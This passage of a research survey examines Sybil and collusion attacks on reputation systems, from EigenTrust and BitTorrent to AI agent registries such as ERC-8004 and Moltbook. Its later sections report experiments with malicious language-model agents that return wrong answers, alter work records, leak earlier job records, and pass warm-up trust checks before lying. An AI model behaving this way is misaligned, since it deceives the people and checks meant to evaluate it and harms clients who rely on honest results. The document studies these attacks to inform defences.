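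In the secure version, several other members compute each member's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. A DHT picks these members by hashing the rated member's identifier. Kamvar and colleagues assume that newcomers cannot choose their position in the DHT. Attackers on Kad and IPFS could choose theirs, so in a similar DHT they might take control of a member's score the same way they took control of a file's entry.

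### The attacks that EigenTrust faced

Kamvar and colleagues simulated file-sharing networks, most with about 60 honest members, including three who were pre-trusted. Honest members sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The attackers had many connections and answered a large share of searches.

| What attackers did | Attackers' share of members | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Sent only false files, without coordinating | Up to 70% | About 10% of downloads false |
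| Sent only false files and rated one another highly | 40% | About 10% false, compared with 87% without EigenTrust |
| As above, but sent genuine files half the time | 27% | 28% false |
| Divided the work: some sent genuine files and vouched for the rest | 39% | 5,000 false downloads for about 400 genuine ones |

The last strategy was the most efficient. Attackers who each mixed genuine and false files had to supply more than 1,000 genuine ones to get the same 5,000 false downloads. All these results assume that members computed the scores correctly, but more than 40% of them, acting together, could have swayed the majority votes.

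Kamvar and colleagues discussed a Sybil attack but did not simulate it. EigenTrust normally picks a source at random, with probability proportional to its score, and reserves a 10% chance for members with a score of zero so that newcomers can prove themselves. An attacker can flood this group with new identities and discard each one after it has sent a false file. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that almost nobody picks them. Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring a CAPTCHA for each new identity, but CAPTCHAs have since become a weak barrier.

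The EigenTrust paper also concedes that the algorithm does not stop a member who sends a virus once in a hundred downloads and behaves well otherwise. This weakness matters more for agents than for music files. An agent that books 99 flights correctly and then steals a passport number would have an excellent score before the theft and perhaps after it.

Traupman raises a related objection, that EigenTrust tends to favour experienced members over trustworthy ones. Scores grow with the number of good transactions, and EigenTrust subtracts the bad ones but otherwise ignores them, so a busy member's score can keep rising despite a fairly high rate of complaints.

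### Why a score that is the same for everyone can be gamed

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping members' names would swap their scores. It is Sybil-proof if an attacker cannot create an identity that scores higher than the attacker did, or that overtakes someone who previously ranked above the attacker.

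Symmetry leaves a reputation function open to Sybil attacks. If an attacker with a middling score built a fake copy of the whole network, with a twin for every member and a copy of every rating, each twin would have the same pattern of ratings around it as the original. A symmetric function would have to give both the same score, so the attacker would control a twin tied for first place with the highest-ranked member.

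Traupman classifies EigenTrust as symmetric because its pre-trusted set is the same for every query. This is debatable, since an attacker can copy a pre-trusted member's ratings but not its special status. Whether or not EigenTrust is symmetric, the simulation and the four-member example show that it is not Sybil-proof.

An asymmetric function can avoid the theorem's result by computing scores from the viewpoint of the member asking for them. The attacker can make a twin of the asker too, but the asker starts from its own ratings, which lead to real members. One such function scores a member by the maximum flow of trust from the asker to that member. All flow to the twins must cross the attacker's links with honest members, as in the cut argument of the previous section, so no twin can score higher than the attacker could.

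This protection applies to each identity separately. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that many Sybil identities together can still gain a great deal under maximum flow. If the attacker's score is 10, a thousand Sybil identities may each score 10 too. AgentValve avoids this problem by using up trust with each payment.

Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total work an attacker's identities receive with the work they contribute. They aim to keep this ratio finite as the number of identities grows. An attacker could still receive several times the work it contributed, but could not get unlimited work for a limited contribution. The researchers show that an earlier impossibility proof by Sven Seuken and David Parkes no longer holds once contributions and gains are defined this way.

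Personal scores have practical drawbacks too. Each asker needs a separate calculation, and Traupman notes that maximum flow takes a lot of computation on very large networks. An assistant that has never dealt with anyone also has no viewpoint of its own, so it has to rely on one supplied by others, perhaps its owner's other agents or a marketplace.

### BitTorrent's direct exchange

BitTorrent avoids false ratings by not using ratings. While two users download the same file, their programs swap pieces of it. Each program favours partners that have recently sent it data and stops serving those that give nothing back, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Sybil identities cannot inflate their own reputation or damage a rival's, because each program relies only on what it has received itself.

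The rule doesn't provide for newcomers, who have no pieces to offer yet, so BitTorrent programs also send data to a few partners picked at random. In 2006, Thomas Locher and colleagues demonstrated BitThief, a program that downloaded complete files without uploading anything, partly by collecting this data meant to help newcomers.

Tit-for-tat also depends on repeated encounters, and Stannat and colleagues note that these are not guaranteed in a large network. Tit-for-tat gives users no reason to stay once they have what they want. Johan Pouwelse and colleagues found in 2005 that more than 80% of BitTorrent users went offline as soon as their download finished.

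Direct exchange suits delegation less well than it suits file sharing, because two agents will rarely want the same kind of thing from each other at the same time. Parts of it may still carry over. A client could pay for a long report chapter by chapter, and either side could stop after one bad instalment. This would limit the loss from each cheat, but it wouldn't work for something delivered all at once, such as a flight ticket. An agent's own records may also be enough for much of its business, since most transfers in AgentValve's Ethereum data were between pairs that had dealt with each other before.

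### Credence and Tribler

Some file-sharing systems did use shared judgements. Walsh and Sirer's *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* describes Credence, which rated files instead of users. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, users cast signed votes on whether a file matched its description, and anyone unsure about a file could ask others for their votes. Credence gave more weight to voters whose past votes agreed with the user's own, and extended this trust through chains of users to voters with whom the user had no votes in common. Each user therefore got a personal judgement of a file, an approach that Cheng and Friedman's theorem supports.

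Walsh and Sirer released Credence on the file-sharing network Gnutella, where people downloaded the program more than 10,000 times. The downloads show interest but not how well Credence would have withstood a determined Sybil attack. Its method also suits files better than agents, because a vote on a file applies to every exact copy, while an agent that did one job well may do the next one badly.

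Tribler, a file-sharing program from Delft University of Technology, used a system called BarterCast to reward people who upload. Each user's copy of Tribler collected reports of who had uploaded how much to whom, and scored other users by the maximum flow between them and itself. Stannat and colleagues report that BarterCast penalised free riders well but was vulnerable to attackers who used several Sybil identities side by side. A successor, NetFlow, also capped the flow through any one member. The cap reduced the gains from Sybil identities but made NetFlow poor at telling contributors from free riders.

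The Delft group has since treated this as a general trade-off. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) examine how far a reputation system can work for many kinds of contribution, do without a trusted party and resist Sybil attacks at the same time. They describe their design as "Sybil tolerant", a more modest aim than Sybil-proof.

### Ranking agents by use and competence

Agents create problems for reputation scores that file sharing did not. Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that one agent may behave very differently from one subject to another. With a single overall score, it could build trust through easy translations and then use that trust to get a financial job. They propose a version of EigenTrust with separate scores for different topics, which they have tested only in simulations. They also observe that older systems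 assume fairly stable identities, while an agent's code can change under the same name, leaving its owner with a good score that a different program earned.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, a ranking for agent marketplaces. "UC" stands for usage (how often other agents call an agent) and competence (how well it does the work). At regular intervals, each calling agent sends the marketplace a signed summary for every agent it has used. The summary gives the number of calls and successes, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk.

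The marketplace uses these reports to build two networks, one weighted by calls and one by results, and runs a calculation much like EigenTrust's on each. It then combines an agent's usage score x and competence score y:

r ∝ xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ

The formula counts only usage at p = 1 and only competence at p = 0. Because it multiplies the two, a popular but incompetent agent ranks lower than it would under an ordinary average.

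To test this against collusion, the researchers simulated a marketplace in which a group of 5 to 10 agents of mediocre skill preferred to call one another. The table shows the group's final share of the total ranking weight for each of three kinds of task.

| Ranking method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Competence only | 8% | 9% | 8% |
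| Plain success rate | 7% | 7% | 6% |

Adding competence reduced the group's weight by about a quarter. Leaving usage out reduced it further, and just counting successes worked best. Krishanamachari and Rajesh explain that the simulation favors the simple methods because an agent performs equally well for every caller and there are plenty of results to count. They expect usage to help when reports are sparse or noisy.

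The more important assumption is that competence is measured accurately. In the proposal, the calling agents measure it, so colluding agents would report on one another's work. In the simulation, the program draws each result from the called agent's true skill and records it correctly, so colluders inflate the number of calls but never lie about how the calls went. They are also slightly slower and riskier than average, which lowers their competence scores. The experiment therefore shows that accurate measurements of competence limit the effect of fake popularity, but it does not test what happens when colluders give one another false ratings.

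The proposal includes measures against false reports. Called agents may confirm how many calls they received, and the marketplace audits 1% to 5% of the relationships between agents in each period. But two colluding agents would confirm each other's numbers, and an audit confirming that a call took place would not show that the answer was good. The marketplace could set its own test tasks with known answers, though everyone would then have to trust the marketplace.

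Krishanamachari and Rajesh also prove a loose limit on what a group can gain from calls among its own members. If the calculation follows calls 85% of the time, as is customary in rankings of this type, and gives all agents the same baseline, ten agents out of 100 could hold up to 86.5% of the usage score. The equal baseline is meant to keep newcomers visible, but it also gives every additional identity some weight, whereas a newcomer to EigenTrust starts at zero. The proposal therefore suggests that marketplaces give less weight to new and unverified identities, which again disadvantages honest newcomers because they might be old cheats under new identities.

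## Measurements of live registries and networks of AI agents

Researchers tested most of the reputation systems above in simulations, choosing how attackers would behave. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering and rating agents, lets researchers observe what people do when identities and ratings cost almost nothing. Its contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues' paper on AgentValve, and every registration and rating is public.

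In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (published in June 2026, revised in October), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all identity and rating events on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a lower-fee network built on top of Ethereum, from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files that agents and raters had linked to, and searched for payments. Because they had complete records of these events, they could count identities and ratings, but they could not tell whether an eclipse attack had hidden any of them from users.

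### Registrations that lead nowhere

Many ERC-8004 identities do not link to the file that is supposed to describe the agent.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
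| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file and a declared service. Even fewer agents may have been able to do useful work, because a declared service can work badly or not at all.

Reserving a name before an agent is ready is legitimate, but few owners later completed the registration. Between 1% and 13% of registrations, depending on the chain, started without a link and gained one later, most within a day. Xiong and colleagues also found that 0.9% of registrations had both a fairly complete file and an owner who stayed active after setting up the agent. Nearly all of these were on Base.

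BSC has the most valid files, but many of them are copies. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is used by 49,187 agents. Almost all of them are on BSC, where they make up about half of all registrations. An assistant looking for a trading agent there would find tens of thousands with identical descriptions.

Copied descriptions and bulk registrations do not prove an attack. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base, then transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Olas, another platform, keeps 605 identities, each linked to a different service, in one shared contract. Anyone who counted identities per address before the Nookplot transfers would have mistaken both platforms for Sybil attackers.

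Other counts also show far more registrations than working agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered there. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a file, and the links yielded structured details for 72. This share is much lower than the one Xiong and colleagues found on Ethereum, perhaps because the earliest registrants were mostly reserving names, or because the two projects retrieved files differently. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little operation, with most of the evidence of activity coming from a small group of agents.

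Registrations have kept growing. Zhang and colleagues report that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. Unless the newer identities are very different from the older ones, that total is a poor guide to how many agents are available for hire.

### Ratings with no sign of a customer

The ERC-8004 contract accepts ratings of an agent from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this rule by using another wallet. Reviewers may attach evidence that they paid the agent or gave it a task, but nobody checks the evidence. The share of ratings without such evidence was 98.7% on Ethereum, 100% on BSC and 99.3% on Base.

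A genuine customer might not have attached a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service. Some ratings also don't require a purchase. For example, one common label on Ethereum is "reachable", which suggests that a program was checking whether agents respond.

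The choice of which agents to rate is harder to explain innocently. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file when the study ended. Across all three chains, about 85% of rated agents lacked a valid file that declared a service. It is hard to see how customers would have found and used so many agents that did not describe what they offered, although some files may have disappeared after customers used the agents, and some customers may have found agents through other websites.

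### How one rating can change an average

The contract can return an agent's average rating, but the ratings it averages often measure different things. The standard deliberately lets people record stars, percentages, response times or income. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 were amounts of revenue. Even ratings with the same label may use different scales. On Ethereum, some people gave "review" ratings out of 5 and others out of 100, so 5 out of 5 could count for less than 40 out of 100.

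The contract also accepts extremely large positive and negative numbers, so a single record can change an average drastically. Suppose ten customers each give an agent 90, and an attacker then submits −1,000. The average falls from 90 to about −9. The median, which is the middle value when all ratings are put in order, stays at 90. It would still be 90 if the attacker had submitted −1,000,000, because only the record's position in the order matters.

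A single rating can outweigh many honest ones if its value has no limit. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that one more rating could bring that average down to zero. If the contract accepted only values from 0 to 100, it could lower the average by less than 0.1.

A median does not protect against many false identities. In the example, eleven ratings of zero would outnumber the ten honest ones and make the median zero. Rated agents averaged only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base, so a few Sybil identities could determine the median for most of them.

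### What a false rating costs

The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues treated an average rating of 90 as the threshold at which a client might trust an agent. On each chain, one top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent's average above that threshold.

They compared this cost with the money that agents on Base had received through x402-type payments. Among agents to which they could attribute at least one payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. The mean was much higher, at $16.74, because a few agents earned far more than the rest.

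These totals are minimums for each agent because they exclude payments that the team could not assign to a single agent. Several agents may share a wallet, and some customers pay into an escrow account that serves the whole market. An agent's past income is also only a rough measure of what an attacker could gain. But the gap is so wide that these details hardly affect the conclusion. Even if a registry used medians and an attacker needed 100 false ratings, the fees on Base would come to $0.27, not counting the small cost of setting up the wallets.

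The typical paid agent has earned 70 cents, so attracting more customers can't be worth much yet. Some of the people behind the ratings may be hoping for rewards from the platforms instead. On BSC, 83% of the descriptions that the team collected for agents' web services concerned rewards and "task farming", which generally means doing many small tasks to qualify for payouts. The study does not establish who is behind the ratings or what they want.

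### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. To find reviewers who might be connected, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent this currency to each reviewer's wallet. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same first funder, directly or through other wallets, and linked groups across the three chains. They then removed all ratings by reviewers in these groups.

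| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The method can flag unrelated reviewers, because people who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange, or use the same platform to set up their wallets, may have the same first funder. The team excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), which removes some of this shared infrastructure. But exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary wallets, and the study describes no step for recognising them. It also reports no false alarm rate. Measuring one would require a list of reviewers whose owners are known.

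The reviewers' behaviour provides separate evidence, which is strongest on BSC. One funder there funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Of these ratings, 73% were exactly 70. Even if some of the other BSC reviewers appear linked only because an exchange funded them, this group still wrote most of the chain's ratings. The group may be an automated rating service rather than a fraud, but a client would still be wrong to count its wallets as 20 independent customers.

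On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those scores were 100. On Base, the most striking group was 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the wallets made any transactions afterwards. The funding test does not link them because a smart contract supplied their money, but Xiong and colleagues traced them to a single operator by examining the funding transactions. The test can therefore miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones.

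Ratings with proof of payment make the results for Base harder to interpret. Flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 such ratings. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is weak evidence that a rating is genuine, since anyone can fill in that field. However, they report that 669 ratings on Base cited a payment code that matched a real transaction, and in all but one case the money went to the same marketplace's escrow account. Only 57 ratings with proof came from reviewers who were not flagged, so flagged reviewers must have written at least 612 of those 669. These reviewers may have been paying their own agents or citing other people's payments, or they may have been real customers whom the test wrongly flagged because their first funds came from a common source.

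The flagged ratings also affected scores differently on each chain. Among agents that kept some ratings after the removal, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum. The increase was 15.9 points for Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service, as one would expect if owners were promoting agents they wanted to sell. The flagged ratings had lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points on BSC and by 0.2 on Base. These decreases look more like the result of programs rating large numbers of agents as a matter of routine than like promotion. Xiong and colleagues also observed such routine rating in the largest groups.

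The 90.6% figure for Base is therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious connection, and the true share of coordinated reviewers could be lower or higher. The conclusion that the ratings are a poor guide to quality is better supported, because it is also based on the missing evidence of use, the mixed rating scales and the thousands of ratings for agents with no description.

### What the standard leaves to outside services

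In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, the standard's designers, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), expected others to deal with false ratings. They wrote that specialised services would probably do the scoring outside the blockchain. The draft also required an agent that accepted a task to authorise the client to rate it. This would have kept strangers from slandering it, but an owner could still have authorised its own Sybil identities to rate the agent. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied has no such requirement.

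According to the agent registration site RNWY, a later text of the standard includes the warning that "Sybil attacks are possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents". The contract's averaging function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings should count, so in principle each client can exclude those it distrusts. But the client first has to know which reviewers to distrust, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers did not exist yet.

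One argument for this division of labour is that no single policy against Sybil identities suits every use. QuickNode, a company whose website lets people browse ERC-8004 agents, makes this argument, and its site gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history. That would probably reduce the influence of the 80 short-lived wallets on Base, but it would also penalise honest newcomers. Another service, Helixa, calculates its own score instead of using the contract's average.

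Outside services help only the clients that use them, and each client has to decide which service to trust. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a general feature of open environments, where agents rely on public infrastructure with no central authority. As the environment becomes more open, the organisation that deploys an agent holds fewer of the necessary controls.

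Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard. Most would make attacks harder, but judging by the defences discussed in earlier sections, each would probably leave some attacks possible.

| Recommended change | Gap that would probably remain |
|---|---|
| Define a test for whether an agent is live, and hide inactive ones from searches | Attackers can copy a valid file for every identity |
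| Give each type of rating a fixed unit and range | False ratings can stay within the range |
| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | Attackers can add more reviewers |
| Link each rating to a verifiable payment or task | Attackers can pay their own agents and keep the money |
| Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example through deposits | Somebody has to judge disputes |
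| Provide a default filter that limits ratings from wallets with a common funder | Honest users of one exchange may share a limit |

The changes would work better together. For example, a limit on ratings per funder would make it harder for an attacker to outvote honest customers in a median. Requiring payments would have the largest immediate effect, since almost no current ratings are backed by evidence, but an attacker could pay itself and lose only the fees.

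The team gave its findings to ERC-8004's proposers and revised the study after hearing from them. The October version still presents all six changes as proposals for future revisions of the standard. It also reports finding no working deployment of the standard's validation registry.

Xiong and colleagues advise against transferring reputation between blockchains before these problems are solved, because manipulation would spread from the weakest chain to the others. At present, an agent's scores on different chains are not significantly correlated. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's identities on several chains and keep its penalties on record even if the owner removed a link. This would make it harder to escape a bad record by switching chains, but the owner could still start again with an identity that had never been linked.

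### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owner accounts

Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened on 27 January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. Fortune (2026) and other outlets then reported that only 17,000 humans were behind them.

On 31 January, the cloud security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register and could not check whether an "agent" was a language model or a person with a script.

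The 17,000 are accounts, so the number of people may be smaller. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) counted 18,651 owners by their X accounts, which Moltbook uses to link agents to people. Of these accounts, 31% had no followers, and the study suggests that their owners created them just for Moltbook.

The average of 88 agents per owner may also misrepresent the typical owner, because a few owners with many agents could raise it, just as a few agents on Base raised the mean income. If one person had registered a million agents, the other owners would have averaged about 29 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered, had posted or commented.

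An owner with many agents is not necessarily carrying out an attack. An airline, for example, may have separate agents for bookings and refunds. Moltbook showed the owner's X account on each agent's profile, so readers could see which agents had the same owner. Wiz described the ratio of agents to owners as a sign of how new such sites are rather than as a flaw. But if 88 agents with one owner all vote for the same post, the site's ranking counts one opinion 88 times.

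Two studies looked for signs that agents on Moltbook were working together, and got quite different results. *The Moltbook Illusion* grouped agents whose names were the same apart from numbers and common endings such as "bot". By this measure, 31.0% of 22,020 agents belonged to groups of three or more. The largest group had 167 members, all with names based on "coalition_node". But 125 agents were in a group based on "Gpt", a name that people could easily choose independently.

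*Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents for four signs of Sybil accounts: identical posts under different names, activity at the same times, numbered names, and replies to themselves. It found at least one sign in 13.7% of them. But two of the signs can appear without a Sybil attack. An agent that replies to itself, as 1,183 did, isn't pretending to be two participants, and unrelated people may get identical posts by giving the same model the same instructions. Only 20 agents showed three or more of the signs.

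Moltbook's data also cannot show how much of the activity came from AI. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first two months, could not determine whether a given agent acted on its own, followed a person's directions or was a person typing. Some of an owner's false identities could therefore be people posing as agents, and none of the four signs would reveal this.

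## Experiments with malicious agents built on language models

Registries, ratings and trust graphs will sometimes fail to keep an assistant from choosing a dishonest agent, so it matters how much damage that agent can do once it has the job. Researchers have started to test this on small groups of agents, usually by making one member malicious and counting how many tasks then go wrong.

### Passing a task along a chain

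*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents that have no manager. An agent that receives a task does the part it can, decides what remains, and passes the rest to another agent along with the work so far. The last agent returns the result to the user. No agent sees the whole plan, so a dishonest one can influence everything that happens after its turn.

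The team gave groups of four agents puzzles in which each agent held only some of the necessary facts. They ran 20 puzzles five times each with two language models. When all agents were honest, groups using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the runs, and groups using the smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 38%. The team then made one randomly chosen agent malicious. The table shows how many of the tasks that an honest group had solved now failed, counting only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

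| What the malicious agent did | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a wrong answer to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Replaced the task with a different one | 100% | 100% |
| Told an honest agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a wrong partial result | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the record of earlier work | 43% | 56% |

With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached the malicious agent in about 70% of runs. A malicious agent that returned wrong answers therefore made the group fail about 70% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, and one that passed on wrong partial results made it fail about a third. Honest agents corrected some of the wrong partial results, and those built on the stronger model did so more often.

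Other attackers wasted time and money. Sending work in circles or to the least capable agent made groups of gpt-6.1-sol agents take 2.4 to 2.7 times as long. One attack made the agents read 7.7 times as much text, which costs more because model providers charge by the amount of text. Malicious agents could also get honest ones to reveal their records of earlier jobs. With gpt-6.1-sol, 94% of the relevant records leaked.

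The team did not measure what happens when an agent refuses to pass a task on, but they prove that if a task misses its deadline, at least one of the two agents at the last recorded handover is malicious. The proof assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive and that honest agents always respond in time. On the internet, an honest agent whose server has crashed would look the same as a malicious one.

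These experiments do not test Sybil or eclipse attacks, because Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents cannot collude, forge other agents' messages or alter the connections between agents.

Sybil identities could make a chain of agents more likely to include a hostile one. If a chain consists of three agents picked at random from a large market where a tenth of the candidates are hostile, it has a 27% chance of including at least one hostile agent. If Sybil identities raise the hostile share to half, that chance rises to 88%. Two hostile agents in one chain could also confirm each other's false results, which none of the attackers in the study could do.

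### A signed record of who did what

To make agents accountable for what they pass on, Laws and colleagues have each agent sign its message and include a hash of the previous message. The user receives the whole chain of messages with the result. Nobody can then change or remove an honest agent's message without breaking the chain. The extra computing time is negligible compared with the time the language models take.

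The chain exposes tampering, but an agent can also sign a wrong answer. The team therefore had a language model audit the record to find the culprit. Across 13 kinds of attack, this auditor and the automatic checks together named the malicious agent 98% of the time. For four of these attacks, the automatic checks could only narrow the blame to two agents, one of them innocent. Wrong partial results were the hardest to trace, with the culprit named 83% of the time.

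The auditor had an easier job than it would have in practice. The team told it that exactly one agent was malicious and required it to name one even if none looked guilty. With four agents, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The team did not test the auditor on records from honest groups, where it would have to accuse an innocent agent every time. They intend it for users who already suspect that something went wrong, but an honest mistake can raise the same suspicion.

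Laws and colleagues expect repeated blame to build up against a malicious agent in a reputation system, but in an open registry its owner could escape it by registering the agent under a new identity (whitewashing).

### Where the attacker sits

An agent's influence also depends on which agents listen to it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one agent kept defending a wrong answer. They tested six language models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, one about common sense and one about choosing software tools. They kept only the questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, and counted how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

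On average, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time when it was the hub of a star-shaped network, where the other five agents heard only from it. The rate was 33% when all six agents were connected to one another, and 24% when the attacker was at an outer point of the star and could reach the other outer agents only through an honest hub.

The researchers explain this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group:

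bᵢ(t + 1) = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)[αbᵢ(t) + (1 − α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's confidence in a given answer in round t, and sᵢ is its confidence before the discussion. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's attention given to agent j. An agent with a high γ sticks to its original view, and one with a high α sticks to its latest view.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, and an honest agent starts with no confidence in the wrong answer. If it hears only from an attacker at the hub who is fully confident in that answer, its confidence rises to 40% after one round and 56% after two, and settles at 67%. With the same values and equal attention to all neighbours, the researchers' formulas give an average of 29% in the fully connected network and 15% with the attacker at a leaf. The three cases ranked in the same order in the experiment.

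The agents do not calculate any of this. The team fitted the values afterwards to the confidence the agents reported, and the model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and dataset. When fitted only to the earlier rounds, the model still predicted the last three rounds fairly well.

Abedini and colleagues focus on a single attacker, but their formula suggests what several Sybil identities could do. In the fully connected example, the attacker has a fifth of each honest agent's attention. If it controlled three of an agent's five neighbours, it would have three-fifths, and honest agents' confidence in the wrong answer would settle at 55%. If it controlled all five, confidence would settle at 67%, the same as for an attacker at the hub. So according to the model, an eclipse attack gives the attacker as much influence over its victim as a hub would have,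 whatever the shape of the network. This assumes that agents respond to several hostile neighbours as the formula predicts.

### Trust scores and a patient attacker

Adding honest agents and instructing agents to be more stubborn each reduced the attacker's success, though stubborn agents also find it harder to agree. The researchers mainly propose making agents give less attention to unreliable neighbours. The system's owner gives each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and squares its accuracy to get a trust score, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64. The other agents see this score beside each of its messages, with instructions to follow trusted agents instead of the majority.

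The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then lies. In the last column, the owner keeps updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, patient attacker | Warm-up and updates, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
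| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

A patient attacker was far more dangerous with fixed scores than with no scores, because the honest agents had instructions to believe it. Updating the scores helped a lot, but with three of the five models the patient attacker still did better than an ordinary attacker facing no defence. The researchers call this a worst case because their attacker knew exactly when the warm-up ended.

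An open network would also have no owner who sets the scores and knows the right answers. If several parties set the scores instead, clients would again have to work out whether those parties were really independent.

### What more votes are worth

A client that doesn't trust any single agent can give the same job to several and accept the majority's answer. This helps when agents make mistakes independently. If three agents are each right 82% of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time.

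Sybil identities can quickly reverse that gain. Suppose five honest agents answer a yes-or-no question, each independently right 80% of the time, and an attacker then adds identities that all vote for the wrong answer.

| Sybil identities added | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 0% |

Even with only two Sybil identities among seven voters, the client would get better results from one honest agent, but it doesn't know which agents are honest. Hiring more agents from the same directory does not help if the attacker can add identities faster than honest suppliers join.

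Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a similar attack on a fixed pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, researchers and reviewers. The attacker replaced some of the agents, up to two of the three that worked in parallel. Later agents accepted and passed on the false results in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model, although reviewers kept some of the errors out of the final answer.

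Bappy and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, but it depends on impersonation. Their program identified an agent only by its place in the sequence, so a substitute could replace it without being detected. As with directory entries, signatures would stop the impersonation but would not stop a supplier that had registered three agents of its own.

### Honest agents that make the same mistake

Agents with different owners can also fail together, because many of them run on the same model or on models that learned from similar data. The usual way to express this is as an effective number of votes, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (a 2026 paper) gives as

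N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their votes. If ρ is 0.5, five voters are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. If ρ is 1, any number of voters is worth one. Sybil identities that always vote alike are in that position, however many names they use.

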